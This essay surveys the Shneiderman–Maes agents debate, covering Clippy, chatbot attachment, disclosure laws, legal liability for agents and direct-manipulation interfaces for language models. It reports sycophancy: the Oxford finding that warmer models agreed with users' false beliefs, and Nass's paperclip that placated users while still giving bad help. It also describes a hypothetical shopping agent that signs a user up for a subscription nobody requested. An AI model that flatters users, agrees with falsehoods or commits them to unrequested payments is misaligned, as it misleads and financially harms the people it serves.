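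The Office Assistant, best known as the paperclip Clippy, came with Office 97 and reached far more people. Some of its technology came from Lumiere, a research project that Horvitz and colleagues started in 1993. In an early study, people worked on a spreadsheet while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts found it hard to tell what people were trying to do. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and tried the feature it mentioned, and the experts then saw this as proof that they had guessed right.

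The Lumiere prototype estimated what a user needed and how likely they were to want help, based on their recent actions, any words they had typed into the help system and a profile of their skills. As with LookOut, the user could set how high that likelihood had to be before help appeared.

Microsoft left out much of this. The Office Assistant used Lumiere's methods to interpret users' typed questions, but it kept no lasting profile of their skills and considered only a short list of recent actions. Simple rules decided when the character should appear with a tip. If someone typed "Dear" at the top of a page, the character might say that they seemed to be writing a letter and offer help, no matter how many letters they had written before. Microsoft switched the character off by default in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

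Luke Swartz's 2003 Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, used theory, interviews and an experiment to examine users' dislike of Microsoft's paperclip assistant. He found that people's reactions depended not only on how the assistant was drawn but also on what they thought it was and what they had been told it was. Their expectations of how an agent should look and behave also varied with the task.

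The bad guesses seem to have been a more basic problem than the character or the interruptions, since people rarely resent an offer that is nearly always useful. The interruptions made each bad guess more disruptive by covering part of the page and requiring an answer. A plain box that did the same would also have been annoying. Koda's players, by contrast, were not much bothered by faces that stayed in place and required no response.

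But the character probably made matters worse in a way that the Stanford research could have predicted. If people apply social rules to computers, they will judge a paperclip that keeps offering unwanted help as they would judge a colleague who did so. Nass later described an informal test of this idea, in which he changed the paperclip so that when a user said its help was no good, it took the user's side and offered to help them complain to Microsoft. The help was as bad as before, but by his account the people who tried this version loved it. That suggests the character's manners mattered, but it is also slightly alarming, because it shows a way to make people happy with software that doesn't work.

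The more honest fix is to make the agent interrupt less. Gustafsson's *Making Agents Less Annoying* describes a character that gave advice in the board game Othello and learned how often to do so from whether the player followed the advice. The paperclip could have learned from its users in the same way.

### Personality without a face

Language models have brought back the human-like interface with hardly any pictures. Most chatbots are a box of text, but the text includes "I", apologies, jokes and questions about how the user's interview went. A 1994 experiment suggests how such wording can affect users. Susan Brennan and a colleague tested an airline reservation system with three styles of message, from the curt "Enter first request" to "How may I help you?" According to Koda, people were equally successful with all three and thought them equally intelligent, but they were more polite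 and phrased requests less directly with the last.

Shneiderman's *Guest Post* (2014) reviews *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his operating system, and argues that human relationships depend on physicality, exclusivity and full disclosure. Software offers none of these in the usual sense, yet people still become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, had warned that people who treat human-like robots as teammates may misuse them because of emotional attachment and may wrongly expect them to take responsibility.

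For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Maes and other researchers from the MIT Media Laboratory and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. At first the voices seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. With every version, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The researchers assigned the versions at random but not the hours of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

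The other recent finding concerns trust, and it weakens the division between what an agent does and how it appears. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher of Oxford (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical questions, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Training the models to be colder did not have this effect. In the study of flattering advice described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style by itself hardly changed people's judgements, but they varied the wording of the advice, while the Oxford group changed the model that produced it.

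A designer could remove LookOut's character without changing any of its guesses. The same training shapes both a language model's manner and its advice, however, so making an agent friendlier can change what it does. This is a new argument for Shneiderman's side, and stronger than most of those he had in 1997, because the harm remains even if users are never deceived about what they are talking to.

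### Telling people it is a machine

New York and California now require some chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers "AI companions", systems that remember a user, ask unprompted about their feelings and keep up a conversation on personal matters. The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must always notify users they know to be minors, and remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

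These rules address the simplest item on Shneiderman's list, deception about whether the user is dealing with a person. They are easy to follow and hard to object to, but it is much less certain that they reduce attachment. The people in Nass's experiments knew they were using computers, and the man in *Her* always knows he is talking to software. Most attached users know this too, so a reminder every three hours gives them no new information.

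The laws also don't cover most of the agents in this debate. Both exempt software used only for purposes such as customer service, and they protect the person who chose to use the chatbot. If someone's agent writes a friendly message to a hotel in their name, neither law requires anyone to tell the clerk who answers that a program wrote it.

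## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose the agent that wrote to the hotel books a room for the wrong week. The hotel wants its money, but the user never chose those dates. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel or the company that made the agent.

Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue of the debate, partly because of his argument linking it to control. He also objected to the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents". In his closing statement in January, recorded by Shneiderman and Maes, he said this language undermined human responsibility. He said he could show the audience numerous popular press articles that presented the computer as the active and responsible party. He wanted it made clear that "either programmers or operators are the cause of computer failures".

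Who is responsible matters to anyone harmed by a failure. When a bank uses a computer to assess loans, someone at the bank chooses the criteria and someone decides to follow the result. But if a clerk tells a customer that the computer turned down their loan, the customer has nobody to argue with.

Shneiderman also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include two topics, how people supervise agents and the interfaces people use to program them. If he was right about the organisers' reasons, the word "autonomous" was already discouraging researchers from studying the human role, but this is only his account of one conference.

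### Maes's answer

Maes anticipated the problem in a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved by Elon University. "People will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent," she said. Her examples were an agent that takes up too much time on a machine and one that buys something its owner doesn't want. She did not answer the question then, and said only that she was convinced people would not be able to live without agents.

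At the end of the January debate, she said that people should take responsibility for their agents, because an agent is software that runs on their behalf and to which they have delegated tasks. She did not see why the problem was specific to agents "as opposed to software in general".

This is closer to Shneiderman's view than it sounds, since his "operators" can include users. But Shneiderman thought control made a user responsible, and a good interface provides control, so a designer who fails to provide it should take some of the blame. Maes thought delegating the task was enough to make the user responsible. They would therefore disagree about someone who delegates in good faith to a badly designed agent.

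Maes's comparison with other software is also weaker than it looks. A spreadsheet always gives the same answer for the same numbers, so its maker can test it before selling it. Her agents changed as they learned, so their users would be responsible for behaviour that nobody had tested.

She has since become more critical of designers. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers reports that she called the engineers of current agents "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She said agents are still easy to trick, and misplaced confidence leads users to trust answers they shouldn't. She did not withdraw her view that users should be responsible for what their agents do. But if poor design leads people to trust an agent too much, its designers deserve part of the blame.

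### Who ruined the photographs?

Shneiderman's autofocus camera focused on a poster and blurred the photographs Alan Wexelblat took of the Atlanta debate. The incident is a useful test of responsibility because nobody blamed the camera. Shneiderman would take part of the responsibility himself for not giving Wexelblat adequate instructions. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the direct user, and the manufacturer might too, for a poor design that failed to provide appropriate feedback.

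The three had different opportunities to prevent the mistake. Wexelblat had the most control, since he aimed the camera and pressed the button, but he did not know about the focusing area. Shneiderman knew about it and could have explained it in a sentence, but he was busy debating. The manufacturer knew that people would lend their cameras to friends and could have made the viewfinder show what was in focus. The photographs were slides, so nobody could see the mistake until it was too late to retake them.

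Maes's rule that users answer for their software doesn't settle this case, because it's unclear who the user was. Wexelblat operated the camera, but he did so for Shneiderman. Many workplace agents involve the same three roles. A software company builds the agent, an employer sets it up, and an employee gives it a task.

Shneiderman did not say how to divide responsibility among the three parties, and he didn't need to when the only harm was some blurred slides. If the camera had been a medical scanner, they would have needed a way to decide who paid.

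### Can a computer be to blame?

Friedman and Kahn (1992), in *Human agency and responsible computing*, argued that the computer should never be assigned any of the responsibility. They reasoned that only a being that can form intentions can be morally responsible, and that a computer has no intentions because it manipulates symbols without understanding them. It therefore cannot be a moral agent, and designers should not suggest that it is one.

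Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned against two kinds of design. One gives people such mechanical roles that they stop feeling responsible for the outcome. The other imitates human intentions, so that people credit the machine with decisions that its designers or users made. Friedman and Kahn discussed APACHE, a system that predicts how likely patients in intensive care are to survive. A doctor can consult its prediction before deciding whether to continue treatment. But if a hospital gets into the habit of following the prediction automatically, the decision has in effect passed to the machine, even though nobody at the hospital chose to give it up.

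People sometimes blame computers. In interviews published in 1995, 83% of 29 male computer science undergraduates attributed some aspect of agency to computers, such as making decisions or having intentions, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The group was small and unusual, but its members knew more about how computers work than most people did.

The premise about intentions is more controversial now than it was in 1992, because language models can produce explanations of their plans and people disagree about whether these reflect real intentions. But there is still a practical reason to accept the conclusion. A program has no money to compensate anyone, and blaming it gives the people who built or used it no reason to be more careful.

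### Agents and user autonomy

Someone can be formally responsible for an agent and still have little say in what it does. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed that researchers judge agents by their effect on user autonomy, as well as by usual standards such as competence, efficiency and reliability. User autonomy is a person's capacity to set goals and pursue them by means they understand and endorse. The paper identifies several features of an agent that can support or undermine this autonomy. The examples in the table are invented.

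| Feature | An agent that undermines autonomy | An agent that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: whether the agent can do what the user wants | A calendar agent cannot keep mornings free, so the user has to take meetings then | The user can block out any hours they like |
| Complexity: how hard it is to get the agent to do it | The option exists, but it is one of sixty settings with obscure names | The user can ask for free mornings in a sentence and check the result |
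| Misrepresentation: whether users get a true picture of the agent | A shopping agent promises the best price but searches only shops that pay its maker | It lists the shops it searched and any payments |
| Fluidity: whether the agent can follow the user's changing goals | A grocery agent keeps ordering meat for someone who has become a vegetarian | It notices the rejected items and asks whether to stop |

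None of this requires the user to control every detail. A person who is happy to let an agent choose the brand of flour loses no autonomy when it does. Misrepresentation weakens Maes's argument most, because the user of the dishonest shopping agent never agreed to delegate to a program that works partly for the shops.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also considered when limiting a user's autonomy is justified. An agent that refuses to send abusive messages to a stranger restricts its owner, but few people would object. But if an agent's makers decide which requests it will refuse, they also take on some responsibility for the requests it carries out.

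### What responsibility usually requires

It usually seems unfair to blame people unless they knew what they were doing, could have done otherwise, and could have foreseen the harm. Delegating to an agent makes all three conditions less likely to be met. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than $50. The agent finds one for $45, but that price is only for members, so it also signs the user up for a membership that costs $90 a year and renews automatically.

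The user lacked *knowledge* of the membership when the agent accepted it. A person who buys the grinder themselves at least has the offer in front of them, even if they don't read it.

They had control in the sense that they could have stopped the agent at any time. But the agent completed the order in a minute, while they were making dinner, and the stop button was little use because they had no reason to press it.

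*Foreseeability* concerns what a reasonable person would have expected, even if this user did not think about it. The user should have expected that the agent might choose a bad grinder, but most people would not expect a request for a grinder to lead to a subscription unless they had read about such cases.

The developer's responsibility is weaker too. Its engineers may know that the agent sometimes accepts offers like this, but they did not know about this user or this shop. The shop may have designed the page to steer buyers into the membership. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can no longer predict their behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it.

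But people can be responsible for an earlier decision even if they could not control what followed. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car but chose to drive while tired. Similarly, the user chose to give the agent a payment card, and the developer chose to let it accept subscriptions without asking. Matthias's gap is therefore narrower than it first appears, because both could have set a limit beforehand.

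Maes's marketplace, Kasbah, shows how limits help assign responsibility. Sellers there gave their agents a minimum price, so it was fair to hold the sellers responsible for any sale above it. The buyer of the grinder also set a limit, $50, but it covered only the grinder's price, not the total cost. A better design would have applied the limit to both.

### Contracts made by programs

Lawyers had to decide who is responsible for automated purchases long before language models existed. In 1999, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, produced the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own law on electronic records. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a valid contract even if no human knew what they did or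 what the terms were. A federal law of 2000 also allows contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The commission's commentary explains that an electronic agent is a tool, and that the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. Maes had said almost exactly the same thing two years earlier. The drafters also anticipated programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

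Under these rules, the buyer of the coffee grinder would probably have to accept the membership unless some consumer protection law applied. The act does allow a person who mistakenly orders 100 grinders instead of one to cancel if the seller's program gave them no chance to correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. But this covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's program, and does not clearly cover an error by the buyer's own agent, a situation that was rare in 1999.

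The word "agent" is misleading about legal responsibility. In the January debate, Maes compared software agents to travel agents. A human travel agent who books the wrong flight may have to pay for it, and the person an agent acts for does not always have to honour a deal the agent had no authority to make. But according to the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. A user who delegates to software therefore gives up some of the protection they would have with a human agent.

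In 2020, Singapore's highest court decided a case about a program that had made absurd trades. A fault had cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside prices. A program belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, then sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Since a program has no knowledge, the majority of the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote it. He had not expected to trade with anyone who was mistaken about the price, so B2C2 won.

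The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a different approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to perform it. But if that person could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on it. A shop that received an order for 10,000 coffee grinders from a private address could not simply insist on payment. The membership is a harder case, because the shop could argue that many people want one.

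This model law has the best rule for unexpected actions, because it keeps the user responsible in ordinary cases without letting others exploit an obvious malfunction. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, though.

### The airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that explained this.

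Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its February 2024 decision, the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

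The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. Still, it is a clear example of what Shneiderman had warned about, because Air Canada tried to blame its software and lost. It also fits Maes's rule, because the airline had delegated the work of answering customers to the chatbot. The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's makers should bear some of the cost.

### Agents that shop on other companies' websites

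A shopping agent also affects the shops it visits. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can buy things on Amazon when its user asks. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and by refusing to stop when Amazon asked.

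The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. A district judge sided with Amazon and issued an order to keep the assistant out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her ruling extended to AI agents the principle that a platform can shut out a third party even when its users have agreed to the access.

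The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order in March 2026 and threw it out on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Comet works, which the judges examined closely. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

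McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the key sentence, which calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Shneiderman wanted people to think of software as a tool so that humans would take responsibility for it. The judges also thought of the assistant as a tool, but they treated the user as the responsible human, and the company that designed it benefited.

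The judges said their ruling did not establish a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as a claim that its assistant had harmed someone. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result depended on the traffic passing through the user's computer, so developers take a greater risk with agents that run elsewhere. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a provider that does too much for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party.

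The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent, and rejected it partly for that reason. But they noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman warned that people could break such terms without knowing it, since few check whether every site they visit allows agents.

Amazon has since relied on those terms. It asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent. People who sent Muse to shop there saw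 a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without being able to see them. The customer agreed to Amazon's conditions but can't easily check either statement.

### Whether the law has followed Maes or Shneiderman

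Contract law has mostly been consistent with Maes's position. The person or company that uses a program is bound by what it does, and the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result on access to websites.

Shneiderman has won the argument over whether people can blame the machine. The Air Canada decision went his way, and since January 2026 a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, so courts still have to divide the blame, as Shneiderman did with his photographs.

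His view that designers should answer for bad designs has made less progress. The European Union has gone furthest. From 9 December 2026, its member states must apply a revised product liability directive that counts software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer, without proving carelessness, if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the buyer with the unwanted membership. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

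The law is therefore mixed, and it is least satisfactory for private individuals. Air Canada chose its chatbot, could test it, and could spread the cost of its mistakes over millions of passengers. A person with a shopping agent cannot test it and may have accepted terms that limit the developer's liability. Holding users responsible is fair when they could have set a limit or checked the order, provided people can supervise agents well enough to catch such mistakes. The developer is usually better placed to prevent purchases that no reasonable user would have expected, by making the agent ask before it agrees to any payment the user did not mention.

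## Chat and direct manipulation as ways to use language models

Most people still instruct language models by typing into a chat box. A $50 limit on a coffee grinder is easy to put into words, but many other wishes are harder to express. Kim and Kim point out in *ABRA* (2026) that an agent can now reply with a table, a flowchart or an interactive page, but its user still mostly has to answer in sentences.

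### What is wrong with a chat box

Suppose a chatbot has drawn a poster for a school concert, and the user likes everything except a small trumpet that is too close to the title. In a drawing program, they would drag it down and stop when it looked right. In a chat, they have to describe it ("the smaller trumpet, on the left"), say how far to move it and wait for a new picture. If they write "down a bit", the model may move it too far or change the title as well. An empty text box also doesn't show them that they could have asked for four layouts to choose from.

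In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) noted that these problems had led designers from typed commands to direct manipulation forty years earlier. They also described problems specific to chat. A prompt usually names both an action and the thing to act on, so people have to rewrite part of it to reuse it. People also write to a chatbot as they would to a person, with "please" and "thank you", and avoid helpful tactics that seem odd in conversation, such as repeating an instruction several times. In ChatGPT at the time, a request to go back to an earlier version was itself added to the message history and could affect later replies.

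Some chat products now give users a fixed place to look at their work. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) describes Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas, which put the document or code in a workspace beside the conversation. Users still build the document largely through dialogue.

### The gulf of envisioning

The gulfs of execution and evaluation describe how hard it is to act on a system and to judge the result. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) proposed a third gulf for language models, the distance between what a user first has in mind and a prompt that would get them a good result. Norman's seven stages included forming an intention, but the researchers thought the field had mostly taken that stage for granted. Ordinary software helps users form an intention because designers arrange the controls around the steps of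 a task, whereas a chat box leaves users to work out the steps themselves.

Their example is a toast for a friend called Taylor. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce something generic. To get a better result, the user could explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a heartwarming five-minute toast with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. But the user has to think of all those details before seeing any of the toast.

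The researchers divided the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to set out the task so the model can do it. Someone shortening two pages to one decides what to cut as they go and may be unable to list those decisions in advance. The instruction gap is not knowing which words will work, such as whether "punchy" will produce short sentences or jokes. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the result. A user who never planned the toast has nothing to compare it with, so they can't tell whether the model could have done better.

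That last gap differs from the gulf of evaluation, which comes from poor feedback. The user can read every word of the toast but has no opinion about what it should contain. Asking for a quick draft and then improving it may not help, because people tend to fixate on the first version they see. The researchers cite a study in which artists who handled and rearranged objects before drawing them produced more original still lifes.

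This theory builds on earlier psychology, and the third gulf overlaps with the older idea of semantic distance. A human speechwriter would also struggle with "Write a toast for Taylor", but would ask questions first, and a chatbot can do the same. Better models should narrow the instruction gap because they can handle more phrasings. They can't close the intentionality gap, because no model can infer what the user hasn't yet decided.

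### What language does better

Subramonyam and colleagues also give one of the best examples in favour of prompts: "rewrite these appliance installation instructions for a five-year-old". No company would put a button for that in a word processor. Prompts let people ask for any new goal they can describe, while direct manipulation requires a designer to have foreseen what they will want.

A single phrase can also refer to many objects. Masson and colleagues conceded that typing "all red circles" can be easier than clicking on each one. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman had noted this weakness of direct manipulation in 1985.

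The third advantage is that people already know a language. To list every Python file larger than a megabyte, terminal users once had to remember a command full of symbols. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, notes that they can now type the request as a sentence and let the model write the command. They may still need some training, since they have to learn which requests a given model can interpret.

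Kim and Kim sensibly suggest that chat works well when people can easily put their intention into words, and badly when they can't or when their intention concerns something already on the screen. The toast example shows that the same person can experience both situations within a few minutes.

### Pointing at what the model has made

Masson and colleagues built DirectGPT, which keeps the prompt and adds direct manipulation. The text, code or picture stays in one place on the screen. If the user selects the words "a White Rabbit" in a story and types "add description of its tail", the program sends the model the whole passage with a blank where the selection was and asks it to rewrite the selection. The program then puts the answer in the blank, so the rest of the story stays the same even if the model misinterprets the request.

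Users can also drag things into the prompt. For example, after typing "draw a black line from here to there", they can drop a petal onto "here" and a point on the page onto "there". Each prompt then becomes a button, so a user who has applied "synonym" to one word can click its button and then any other word. An undo command reverses the last operation, however many objects it changed.

Twelve people who had programmed and used ChatGPT before edited stories, code and simple drawings with DirectGPT and with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The two interfaces used the same model.

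| | DirectGPT | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Tasks that ran into the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |
| Usability, out of 100 | 92 | 53 |

The comparison favoured DirectGPT, since three-quarters of the tasks involved changing particular parts of something. The model, GPT-3.5, was also weak by current standards. When people asked it to remove a smiley face's nose, it often removed the eyes too. A better model would help the chat version more than it would help DirectGPT, which already prevented many such mistakes.

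People judged their results much closer to the target with DirectGPT when they edited stories or drawings, but hardly any closer when they edited code. Pointing is most useful for things that have no names. Programmers can write "the first inner for loop" and be understood, but one of them called describing places in a long text "horrible".

The interface also changed how people wrote. Eight of the twelve participants addressed the chat version as they would a person, though it had no cartoon face, and some thanked or encouraged it. They stopped doing this with DirectGPT, which one participant said "did not feel like an assistant". That fits Shneiderman's view that an interface's design affects whether people think of software as a tool.

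### Sliders made from words

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the phrases of a prompt into controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number with buttons to raise or lower it. The slider helps someone who wants the whole text to be slightly less funny, which selecting a sentence doesn't.

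The slider works on the model's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among them. The system computes these probabilities with and without "funny" in the prompt, and multiplies the difference between their logarithms by the slider's value, λ, which runs from 0 to 3:

log *p*(slider at λ) = log *p*(without "funny") + λ × [log *p*(with "funny") − log *p*(without "funny")]

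Suppose "glitter" has a probability of 1% without "funny" and 2% with it. Setting λ to 0 gives 1%, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary 2%. Setting it to 2 gives 4%, and 3 gives 8%, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The system uses the same arithmetic to show which words a control affected. Clicking "funny" highlights the words it made more likely in green and those it made less likely in red, which narrows the gulf of evaluation.

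Twelve people who used language models every day tried to reproduce target texts with these controls and with ordinary prompts. Their texts met an average of 3.61 out of 4 criteria with the controls and 3.31 without. The gain is modest, and the task showed people what to aim for, which removed much of the gulf of envisioning. They rated the controls far higher than prompts for discovering new preferences (6.00 against 3.08 out of 7), probably because the system could suggest some.

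Somebody has to name a preference before people can turn it into a slider. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a system that gets around this by having the model answer the same prompt several times, finding how the answers differ, and offering those differences as sliders. A user who had never thought about whether a toast should be sentimental might consider it after seeing the slider.

Other researchers have the model build a whole interface. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks in words why a company lost customers in May, gets a chart with a region menu and date selectors, and uses these to refine the question by hand. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, found that people overwhelmingly preferred such custom interfaces to the usual formatted text when they ignored how long the model took to produce them. A generated slider can respond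 immediately, but a user who needs a control the model left out has to ask and wait again. Most of these systems also discard the interface at the end of the session, a problem that *TaskArtisan* (2026) addresses with parts that people can reuse on new data.

Kim and Kim's system, ABRA, instead gives agents four ready-made views, including a table and a graph of connected points, and lets the agent decide what each action means. Drawing a line between two points might make one step of a project depend on another, or record that two people know each other. In their demonstration, a user shortens "Forward" to "FW" in one cell of a table of footballers, and the agent offers to do the same in the rest of the column.

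This is a clever combination of direct manipulation with an agent that infers intentions, but it gives up some predictability. A person who has learned what a line means in one task may be wrong about what it means in the next. The agent publishes the current meanings so that users and other agents can look them up, and Kim and Kim tested whether models could do this. The models almost always produced valid updates to a view they owned, but when building a workspace from scratch, they included exactly the expected views only 33% to 53% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether people read or understand the published meanings.

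### Mouse or prompt: an experiment with maps

All these systems combine language with direct manipulation, which leaves open how much people would use each if they had both. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* Eighteen people, two thirds of them professional data journalists, made interactive maps with a program called cartokit. Users change a map with menus, buttons and sliders, and cartokit writes the JavaScript for it.

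Cartokit records each mouse action as a small structured edit, such as "set this layer's type to a shaded map". The researchers added a prompt box and had GPT-5 translate each prompt into the same kind of edits. For example, if someone asks to see the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours, the model might produce four edits: make the layer a shaded map, use the column with the Democratic lead, divide the values into equal intervals, and apply a red and blue scale. The system blocks any output that isn't a valid edit, so a prompt can't break the map. Because prompts and mouse actions produce the same kind of edits, people could also undo a prompt's effects step by step and see them in the ordinary menus.

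Each person used three systems: cartokit with the mouse alone, cartokit with both methods, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that worked from prompts and also used GPT-5. With each, they had up to 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*, then 10 minutes to make a map of their own.

| Reproducing a map | Mouse only | Mouse and prompts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 18 | 18 | 9 |
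| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | More than 30 min |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 4.33 | 4.86 | 10.02 |

When people could use both direct manipulation and prompts, only 181 of their 2,946 edits (6.14%) came from prompts. They wrote 55 prompts, about one and a half per person per task, and several people completed a task without writing any. The difference in time between the two versions of cartokit may be due to chance, but adding prompts clearly didn't make people much faster.

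People most often avoided prompts because they already knew how to make the change themselves. One expert said that describing it "didn't feel faster". The menus also led people through the work, from the type of map down to the colours, so they could recognise the next choice instead of having to think of it. One near-novice showed an example of the instruction gap. They had more trouble with the menus than anyone else and needed the help that prompts offered, but they wrote none while reproducing the map because they didn't know how to phrase one.

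People used prompts mainly for repetitive work. Setting the boundaries between colours took six to nine actions by hand, so one person asked the model for steps of ten percentage points instead. Others spent time styling the 2024 election results and then asked the model to give the 2020 results the same look. A few used a prompt as a last resort. One couldn't find the column listing each power plant's energy source, because the menu hid it while the map was set to show quantities. They asked how to show it, and the model changed the setting and selected the column. Some tried requests that they knew the menus couldn't handle, such as combining data from different layers.

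Ten of the eighteen people stopped using the model after errors or delays, in some cases after a single failure. When it got a request partly right, people corrected the rest with the mouse, but they didn't always notice what was wrong. One expert asked for a map of the Democratic lead and missed that the model had mapped total votes instead, because the result looked plausible.

The 6.14% figure is a share of edits, which isn't the same as a share of the work, because a person who tries five colours before choosing one makes five edits, while a prompt that picks the right colour makes one. More importantly, the shared edit language limited the model to what the menus could do. This made prompts safe but removed their greatest advantage, which is reaching goals that no designer foresaw. The experiment therefore shows a preference for the mouse only on tasks that can be done with the mouse.

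Mapping is also unusually well suited to direct manipulation. All eighteen participants had used mapping or graphics software before, while only eleven had programmed with a language model. Results appear on the screen at once, and designers have had decades to work out which controls map-makers need. If the pattern holds elsewhere, Ziegler and colleagues expect it to be in fields with similarly mature tools, such as image editing and computer-aided design. The study provides little evidence about tasks such as writing a toast, for which nobody has worked out the right controls.

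The comparison with Copilot is already out of date. In July 2026 the researchers gave the same three map tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It finished two without help and the third after two corrections, taking between 6 and 21 minutes. This excludes the time needed to write the instructions, but a person could do something else while the agent worked. The researchers still expect people to have trouble judging what an agent has changed. They concluded that the two methods complement each other, and the menus did help people write prompts. Of the four near-novices who succeeded with Copilot, three had used cartokit first and may have picked up terms and steps from it, and the fourth was a professional cartographer.

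### Why programmers went back to the terminal

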